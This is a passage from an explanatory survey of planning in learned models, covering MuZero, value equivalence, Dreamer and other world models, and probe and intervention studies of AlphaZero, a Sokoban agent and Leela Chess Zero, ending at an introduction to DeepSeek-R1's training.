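In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although its network had 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. Its training searches in Go took only about 0.1 seconds each, but MuZero still played as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the exact rules when both programs searched for 10 seconds.

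The Atari scores below are percentages on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

| Program | Type | Frames of experience | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Model-free | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | Model-based | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | Model-free | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Model-based | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

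MuZero beat R2D2, the previous leader, in 42 of the 57 games. It also beat SimPLe in every game, but SimPLe had learned from about two hours of play, whereas MuZero's 20 billion frames amount to more than ten years. MuZero Reanalyze learns more from limited experience by rerunning the search on old games with the latest network, which gives it fresh training targets.

To separate the effect of the training method from that of the network design, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained nearly the same network on *Ms. Pacman* using Q-learning without search. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. The experiment shows that search-based training worked better than Q-learning, but not that the learned model was accurate.

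EfficientZero (Ye et al., 2021) adapted MuZero to the two-hour setting. Its loss has an added term that pulls each predicted hidden state towards the one that h computes from the real next observation, so the model gets a detailed training signal at every step, even when there is no reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), EfficientZero also predicts a "value prefix", the total reward over several steps, so it need not predict the exact timing of each reward.

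### A use outside games

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) applied MuZero to a problem streaming services face. A video encoder has to decide how coarsely to compress each frame while keeping the whole file within a size limit. Bits used on one frame are not available for later ones, so the choices form a sequence, like moves in a game. Some videos are far harder to compress than others, so a fixed target would make a poor reward. The reward instead depends on how the program does against its own earlier performance.

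MuZero's video files were on average 6.28 per cent smaller than those produced by the standard method in libvpx, a widely used open-source library, at the same measured picture quality. The standard method uses hand-written rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from planning and how much from learning in general.

### Why a model need not resemble the world

Suppose a maze has a white room with a lever that delivers cheese and a black room with a lever that delivers sugar pellets. The rat values both foods at 4, and the run ends when it presses either lever. The rooms look and smell different, but they have the same value, and each action earns the same reward in both. MuZero's loss doesn't penalize it for treating them as the same, so it could represent both rooms by one hidden state and still plan perfectly.

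In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a definition. The definition uses a set of policies Π and a set of value functions V. For any policy in Π and value function in V, a model gives each state an updated value through the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

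Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result in every state, with every policy and value function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and value functions therefore gets the same results from either model.

A value-equivalent model can be wrong about what happens next. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward, γ = 1, and the action leads half the time to a state worth 4 and half to a state worth 0. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 2, gives the correct update. But if the value of the state worth 4 rises to 10, the correct update becomes 5, while the model still gives 2. Requiring the model to be right for both value functions would rule out this mistake.

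As the set of policies Π and the set of value functions V grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one remains. With 100 states and 4 actions, a model contains 40,000 transition probabilities. If the policies in Π together cover every action, each independent value function in V imposes 400 conditions on those probabilities. Ten functions therefore leave most of the model undetermined, and 100 are needed to determine it completely.

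This freedom helps when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues trained some models for value equivalence and others to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then compared them on navigating four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models usually led to better policies, and their advantage was greatest when the models had the least capacity.

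The same freedom is a drawback when the goal changes. If the cheese later makes the rat ill, a model that merges the two rooms cannot lower the value of one without lowering the other until it learns to tell them apart. Adams and Dickinson's rats adjusted to such a change from the start, but a value-equivalent planner could fail the same test because its model has discarded the difference between the foods.

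### How accurate is MuZero's model?

Training pushes MuZero towards value equivalence but does not guarantee it. In a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm and colleagues showed that a simplified version of MuZero's loss sets an upper limit on the error in the model's values. A loss of zero would therefore guarantee a value-equivalent model, but real training never reaches zero.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the remaining error. The researchers trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari game *Breakout*. They fed sequences of actions into each model and compared the total predicted reward with the total those actions earned. Predictions for the next few steps were very accurate. The error grew with the number of steps, even for actions the agent would have chosen, and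 even within the 5 or 10 steps covered in training.

The models were less accurate for actions that their agents rarely took. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate scores to the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a longer search will not find a better policy if the model gives that policy a low score.

He and colleagues next replaced the trained priors with equal priors for all actions, so that the search could go anywhere. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and *Breakout*. With the trained priors, planning improved on the policy network in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though not in *Breakout*. The prior mainly saved time in AlphaGo, but in MuZero it also keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

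This test was harsher than MuZero's normal conditions because He and colleagues had removed the value network and estimated values with long random rollouts inside the model. When they ran the complete program, search did substantially better than the policy network alone throughout training.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined MuZero's hidden states by training it together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. They did this for 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined moves and blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In *Breakout*, the ball was missing even from decoded pictures of the current screen.

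A decoded Gomoku search tree contained impossible positions. In one, a player had placed a stone on an occupied point, and in another, White had completed five in a row after Black had already won. The model's value for the second position still favoured Black, so the model had in effect carried the result past the end of the game. Across 500 games, its values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves beyond the end.

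Averaging helps explain how MuZero can play well with such a model. If five value estimates along a line of play are wrong by +0.3, −0.2, +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2, their average is wrong by only 0.02. Guei and colleagues found that errors partly cancelled like this in Go. In *Pong* the errors tended to be in the same direction, so averaging made little difference, but they did not keep growing. More search continued to help in both board games, but thousands of simulations per move made play worse in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*.

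### Does planning help during training or at the moment of choice?

Hamrick and colleagues found that planning helps MuZero mainly during training. To measure this, they switched each use of search on and off in eight tasks, including 9 × 9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

| Where the program used full search | Median score |
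|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead for targets) | 46.7 |
| Training targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Once training had finished, search improved performance little in most tasks. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The Go result is consistent with AlphaGo Zero, where search added 2,130 Elo points to the network's rating.

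Looking far ahead was rarely necessary. Policies trained with searches only two steps deep performed reasonably well even in Go and *Sokoban*. After training, raising the number of simulations from the usual number to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points, probably because errors in the model accumulated.

Hamrick and colleagues also tried a breadth-first search, which examines every action regardless of its prior. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator. The errors must therefore have come from the value network, the only learned part that this search relied on. Its training had included few of the situations that unlikely actions lead to.

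Planning can help less in new situations than people often expect. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a simplified version of *Ms. Pacman* and tested them on unfamiliar mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and using more than 125 simulations lowered performance. Even when they searched with the real simulator, the agents scored far below the level they would have reached with training on those mazes. A good model therefore helps little in new situations if the policy and value networks do not generalise to them.

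### Training a policy in imagination

Dreamer, a series of programs led by Danijar Hafner, takes the opposite approach to modelling. Its world model learns to predict what the agent will observe, including details that do not affect reward. Dreamer then trains a policy on experience simulated by the world model, which its developers call training in imagination. The policy chooses actions without a search. Like Dyna, Dreamer plans in the background, but it trains its policy entirely on simulated steps.

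The third version learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Getting a diamond requires many steps, such as gathering wood and making tools, each building on earlier ones, and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value predictions or the picture predictions from shaping the model's internal representation, and found that the program depended mainly on predicting pictures.

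This seems to conflict with value equivalence, which treats such detail as waste. The likely explanation is that video frames provide more training signal than rewards do. Every frame contains thousands of numbers to learn from, while a reward in *Minecraft* may arrive only after minutes of play. He and colleagues suggest that predicting observations may help a model generalise when data are scarce, and EfficientZero's extra loss term is based on similar reasoning.

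Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, went further with Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings alone and never played *Minecraft* during training. It had 2,541 hours of video with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict how the video continues after each action.
2. The program learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks, such as mining iron.
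3. The policy practised inside the world model, starting from recorded situations. Training reinforced actions that turned out better than expected and penalised the policy for moving far from its imitation of people.

A policy trained this way can exploit a world model that is too optimistic. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap therefore trained the world model's predictions only on ordinary footage, leaving out the clips they had selected because the player succeeded. They also designed the network so that its predictions depend on the agent's actions but not on the agent's task.

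Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in about seven of 1,000 hour-long test games, or 0.7 per cent. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for an imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model. The diamond rate is low, but the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier program had obtained a diamond by learning from recordings alone.

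Most of the world model's knowledge could come from video without any record of the player's actions. When the model had actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its predictions improved 85 per cent as much as with the full set of actions on one measure of quality, and just as much on another. This matters for robots, because recordings of motor commands are much scarcer than video.

### Learned models for robots, cars and computers

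Several systems from 2026 also predict what a machine will see. Nvidia's DreamDojo turns motor commands into simulated video. Nvidia trained it on 44,000 hours of first-person human video and then adapted it to particular robots. It runs at 10 frames a second and stays stable for more than a minute, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. Waymo's world model for self-driving cars generates camera images and distance measurements. The Japanese motoring site Response.jp (2026) reports that it can simulate events too rare to record in quantity, such as meeting a tornado or an elephant.

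Other systems use a learned model when choosing an action. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits planning for navigation and object handling into two levels. One model generates nearby states that the robot could reach, and the planner joins these into a route. A second model infers the actions that lead from each state to the next. The system performed 135 per cent better than planning with a single-level model, because it never has to simulate a long sequence of small actions. It outperformed trained policies and planners based on diffusion models by 38.5 per cent.

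Researchers have also built such models for agents that operate computers. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), one network proposes an action, predicts the resulting screen and may then revise its plan. Reinforcement learning teaches it when another prediction is worthwhile. The benefit depends on what other guidance the agent has. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports little gain for agents that already have a tutorial to follow.

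### What a person can inspect

Each node in AlphaZero's search tree represents a board position that a person can inspect. MuZero's tree also records priors, visits and values, and each branch still corresponds to a sequence of actions, but its nodes contain hidden states instead of board positions. In Go, a person can play the moves on a board to see which position a branch should represent, but can't tell whether the hidden state matches it. If nobody has written down the rules, finding out where the actions should lead requires the real environment or a separate simulator.

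Adding a decoder makes the hidden states visible with little harm to play. Guei and colleagues found no consistent loss of playing strength across their five games, and Hamrick and colleagues found that learning to reconstruct observations made the model slightly more accurate without much changing how MuZero behaved. However, training with a decoder also changes the hidden states, so a clear picture from such a program does not prove that an ordinary MuZero stores the same information. Information about an object missing from the picture may also still be in the hidden state. The ball in *Breakout*, for example, covers only a few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out with almost no penalty.

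People can test Dreamer 4's world model by playing inside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap gave a player 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, with the model generating each frame in response to the mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to invent large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4 sometimes changed items in the player's inventory, and it takes into account only the last 9.6 seconds.

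Such a test checks the model's predictions, but not the reasons for the policy's actions. MuZero's search tree records the alternatives it considered before each action. Dreamer 4 does not search when it plays, so it leaves no such record. Its policy also works from the network's internal representation, while the pictures are produced only for people to look at. A prediction that looks realistic may therefore leave out whatever led the policy to act.

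Some researchers want world models that do not reconstruct images. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces one such version, Dreamer-CDP, on the grounds that reconstruction can make an agent concentrate on striking but irrelevant details. Earlier versions without reconstruction had performed worse on difficult tasks. If designs that don't reconstruct images come to perform as well as those that do, engineers will have less reason to build world models that people can watch.

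## What have the networks learned, and do they look ahead on their own?

A policy that acts without search leaves no tree of alternatives to inspect, so researchers can look for its reasons only inside the network. There they study activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as they process an input. A single layer of AlphaZero's chess network produces 16,384 activations, all unlabelled. Researchers interpret them by two main methods. Probes test whether some piece of information can be read from the activations. Interventions change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

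If a probe can predict a network's later moves from its activations, the network represents a plan. If altering those activations changes the network's current move, the plan affects the output. Neither result shows that the plan decides the output, because another part of the network may push the output more strongly towards a different move.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

A probe is a small, separate model, often just a weighted sum:

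g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations in one layer for one position. Researchers choose the weights w and constant b so that g matches a known property of the position, such as how many more pawns one side has. They leave the network unchanged, then test the probe on positions they did not use to fit it.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted such probes to every block of AlphaZero's chess network at many points during a million training steps. They looked for the components of the evaluation formula in Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, and for 116 other concepts, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, which AlphaZero had never trained on, and tested them on another 30,000.

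A probe can succeed because a property is easy to work out from the board, even if the network never computes it. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted the same probes to the raw input and to the network before training, when its weights were random. If a probe does better on the trained network than on both, training must have made the information easier to read.

For many concepts it did. The probes' accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy increased with depth over roughly the first 10 of the 20 blocks and then levelled off.

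McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value output from simple counts and scores. When they used only the difference in the number of each piece, the weights settled close to the values people usually give the pieces (a queen is worth about nine pawns) after 128,000 training steps. Material, the total worth of a side's pieces, mattered early in training. King safety and mobility started to matter much more at around 32,000 steps.

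Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, reached a similar conclusion before seeing the other results, by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 16,000 training steps misjudged material and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. Later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

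Some of what AlphaZero learned depended on chance. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. After four training runs that differed only in their random starting points, two of the final networks gave the first reply a prior of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the second reply priors of 86 and 89 per cent.

The probes cover only concepts that somebody thought to test, and most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues found in the later layers by an automatic method remain unexplained. A successful probe also shows only that a concept correlates with the network's activations, not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers, but not from the last block before the outputs. The score also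 contributed almost nothing to predictions of the network's value output.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people had not already named. For a given position, they took the preferred line of play and several rejected lines from AlphaZero's search tree, and ran the network on every position along them. They then looked for a direction in the activations, involving as few units as possible, that matched the preferred line better than the rejected ones at each step. Such a direction may represent the reason behind a plan.

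This produces many candidates, most of them useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
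- **Is it new?** They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the patterns of activation in grandmasters' games, and again from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but with no description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

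| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

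The scores are weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. All four saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there is no comparison with players who only practised. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters may instead have learned the more general lesson that the right move was likely to look wrong. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

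Researchers can find a direction in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, tested whether concepts that people already knew affect AlphaZero's choice of move, and found that they do. They took puzzles grouped by strategic theme, found the direction for each theme and pushed the activations a little way along it. AlphaZero's policy network then solved more of the puzzles on that theme, and the gain was larger for directions that had identified the theme more accurately.

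### Plans in a model-free Sokoban agent

AlphaZero's network learned from search, so a harder test is whether planning can arise in a network trained without it. The best-studied case is Guez and colleagues' Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which plays the puzzle game *Sokoban*.

In *Sokoban*, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the puzzle may become impossible to solve. Players who don't think ahead can therefore make mistakes they can't undo. The DRC has three layers and runs through all of them three times before every move. Guez and colleagues found that its solve rate rose by 4.7 per cent when it received the first screen ten times before acting. The gain may come from planning, but a network could also use the extra time to apply rules of thumb more thoroughly.

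In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a model-free agent. Such an agent has no separate model of its environment, so they counted it as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The first experiments tested whether the agent represents its future actions. For each square of the grid, one set of probes predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another set predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from which side. Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer holds for that square, and its possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead. Adding the neighbouring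 squares' activations hardly helped, so the network stores this information square by square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed as the network kept computing. In one level, the arrows first showed an obvious route that was blocked, and then a longer one that worked. In other levels, the routes grew forwards from a box, backwards from a target, or in several places at once. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program works from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded plans came steadily closer to what it later did.

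To find out whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the activations of the first square on the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated it with directions from random probes.

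| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between random probes. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance of the squares on the short route can drive the agent off it. The trained directions still did much better in every layer, and the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

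Bush and colleagues also examined the agent after every million steps of early training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This makes it more likely that the benefit Guez and colleagues found comes from planning.

The weakest part of the case is the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues inferred this from examples in which a better route replaced a bad one, but examples can't show how the network detects that a route is bad. Explaining that required someone to work out the mechanism.

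### How the agent builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of it in a DRC of the same design. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that matches the game board. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that record planned movement. In one channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will go right. Researchers can therefore read the plan without fitting a probe.

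The network builds routes with its ordinary weights. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of an open row and its target is on square 6, so that the box has to go right from squares 1 to 5. In a simplified version of the process:

1. The first layers detect the box and the target, and activate "push right" on square 1 and on square 5.
2. One set of weights copies the activation a square forwards, to square 2. Another copies it a square backwards from the target, to square 4.
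3. On the next pass both reach square 3, and the route is complete.

Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker than the ones that extend it straight ahead, so routes turn mainly when they can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The weights that extend a route also spread these negative values back along it, which erases the last few squares so that an alternative can form. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the others.

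This is a concrete version of the evaluation that Bush and colleagues had inferred. The weights that move an activation one square to the right encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights part of a learned model of what actions do, even though Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with a model-free method.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked their labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 path channels picked at random still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. When they rewrote the box and agent channels to indicate a different move, the agent made that move 88.1 per cent of the time.

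They also used their account of the mechanism to improve the agent. It had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its long routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 stabilised longer routes, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level. One level is a weak test, but a change based on a wrong account would have been unlikely to work.

In this agent the plan nearly determines the output, because the network derives its next move from the path channels. The account is still incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. They also studied only one network closely, though they found similar channels and weights in four others. The DRC suits the game unusually well, since its layers have the same grid structure as the board and each run through them can extend a route by a square or so. Bush and colleagues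 found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of *Pac-Man*, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Chess is much less regular than *Sokoban*, since a move's consequences depend on an opponent and on pieces all over the board. Leela Chess Zero's network learned to predict the results of a tree search in a single pass. It might do this without looking ahead, if it has learned that a sacrifice is usually right in certain arrangements of pieces, or it might look ahead and work out what happens after the sacrifice.

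In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version of Leela's policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, running without search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads pass information between squares, and each head computes a weight for every pair of squares. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not, which are less likely to be solvable with simple rules of thumb.

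In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

They tested this by activation patching. They ran Leela on the puzzle, then on an altered position in which a small change, such as removing one piece, spoiled the solution. Then they reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If Leela's preference for the right move dropped, that square held information the network needed.

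In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands had an effect large enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of 61 other squares would lower it only to about 37 per cent on average. Of the two remaining squares, the one that differed between the two positions mattered in early layers, and the one where the first move lands mattered in late layers.

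One attention head seems to often pass information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, which Jenner and colleagues describe as moving information backwards in time. The head computes 4,096 weights, and they set only the one linking these two squares to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was enough to lower a probability from 50 to 18 per cent or less, and it was much larger than the effect of removing the other 4,095 weights together.

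A probe could also predict, with 92 per cent accuracy, the best move two turns ahead, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. Probes on a network of the same design with random weights reached only 15 per cent. The accuracy was high partly because the chosen puzzles all have one clearly best line that Leela plays correctly, so the result does not show that probes could predict Leela's future moves this well in ordinary positions.

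So Leela represents a later move, and that representation affects its choice of the first move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela searches, by which they mean comparing several lines of play. Their puzzles also contain unusually many sacrifices, and the results were weaker in positions where the opponent does not capture the piece that has just moved.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same Leela network looks further ahead, to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probes could still predict the landing square of the seventh move better than they could in a random network, but their accuracy was low. Cruz puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about seven moves.

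Cruz also used 609 positions with two good continuations that Leela was about equally likely to choose. Patching a square that mattered only to the later part of one continuation often made Leela more likely to begin the other. We would expect this if Leela compares the two continuations, so it probably does more than follow a single one.

Other results fit less well with a general method of looking ahead. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified was important when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, but much less important otherwise. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while a different head was more active when the line ended without one. Squares where only the opponent landed had little direct effect, although probes could read them.

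Cruz concludes that we can't tell from the evidence whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The two may be hard to separate. The head responds to the same pattern of captures whether it occurs now or several moves later, so Leela appears to reuse one operation at different distances ahead. With a collection of such operations, each suited to a common type of sequence, a network could look ahead well in familiar tactics and poorly elsewhere. The account of the *Sokoban* agent is much more complete, since it specifies how each step of a route produces the next.

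### Solutions found and then overridden

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not see whether its look-ahead ever found the right answer while the network played a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) found thousands of cases in which this seems to happen.

They read off a move from every layer of the network. Each layer adds to the work of the earlier ones, so if all the later layers contribute nothing, the output stage gives the move Leela would play if it stopped computing there. In one puzzle Leela solved, the early layers gave captures, the ninth a check, the twelfth a quiet rook move, and only the final output gave the winning knight sacrifice.

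In other puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using the same difficulty criteria as Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the first had been played, so that it could finish the solution if it started it. Their matching set of solved puzzles had 23,601 positions, so forgotten puzzles are not rare among hard ones.

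In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles where Leela dropped the correct move, the solution involved a sacrifice. About three-quarters of the correct moves gave check, and almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate. In 68.3 per cent of cases Leela instead played a quiet move, one that neither checks nor captures.

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's network on the position after the correct move and on the position after the move Leela had chosen. In 97.0 per cent of the puzzles, the value output gave the correct move the better chance of winning, which is inconsistent with Leela's choice. But each evaluation required another pass on a position one move later, so the comparison is itself a small search and doesn't show that the network had both evaluations available when it chose.

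Leela wasn't following its training either. On each puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so if these positions had appeared in training, the target would have been the solution.

The middle layers may sometimes find the solution by luck rather than by looking ahead. Several layers each propose a move, and the earlier ones tend to favour aggressive moves, so one of them might happen to propose a sacrifice. But two results suggest that luck is not the whole explanation. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the last attention step, and only the last part of the final layer replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker.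 Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

They also removed the single attention weight that links the third move to the first, using puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the final layer. In 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, the correct move no longer ranked first after the removal, so the solution clearly depended on the look-ahead. In the rest, the solution may have reached the same layer by another path or rested partly on rules of thumb.

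Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers override these solutions because of a learned preference for safe play. To measure this preference, they used Stockfish's formulas for king safety and threats to calculate how the moves favoured by each layer would change king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the network's own side.

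They then tested whether this preference causes the failures. They calculated which change in the activations would weaken Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and applied it just before the final layer. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changing the activations in random directions helped much less.

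The 71.7 per cent figure probably overstates how many failures come from the override. The solutions to these puzzles are mostly sacrifices, so any change that makes Leela more aggressive should raise its score, whether or not it had already found the solution. With the same change, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than recover solutions the network had already found. The experiment supports the claim that a preference for safety influences these choices, but Sandmann and colleagues have not identified how the network implements that preference, and they ran the causal tests on only one network.

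Skipping the final layer would keep the network from discarding these winning sacrifices, but would also lower Leela's rating by about 600 points, presumably because the safer move is right in most positions. Sandmann and colleagues had versions of the network that stopped at different layers play each other, always choosing their top move. The version without the final layer was rated 1,670, and the full network was rated 2,268.

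## How do language models combine search and trained judgement?

Leela's policy network chooses a move in a single pass. A language model can use many passes to answer a question, because it produces text in tokens (words or parts of words) and runs once for each. It can write down an intermediate result, use it on later passes and correct it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out such working before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to do this by a model-free method, without tree search. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, uses a language model within AlphaZero's search.

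### Training on checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began as a language model that had only learned to predict text. It then received problems and had to write its reasoning before its answer, in a fixed format. A rule checked each answer by comparing it with the known result for mathematics problems, or by running the code on test cases for programming problems. The model earned rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. At this stage, nobody showed it worked solutions or graded its individual steps.

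The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), belongs to the same family as REINFORCE. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and each attempt gets an advantage that depends on how it did compared with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

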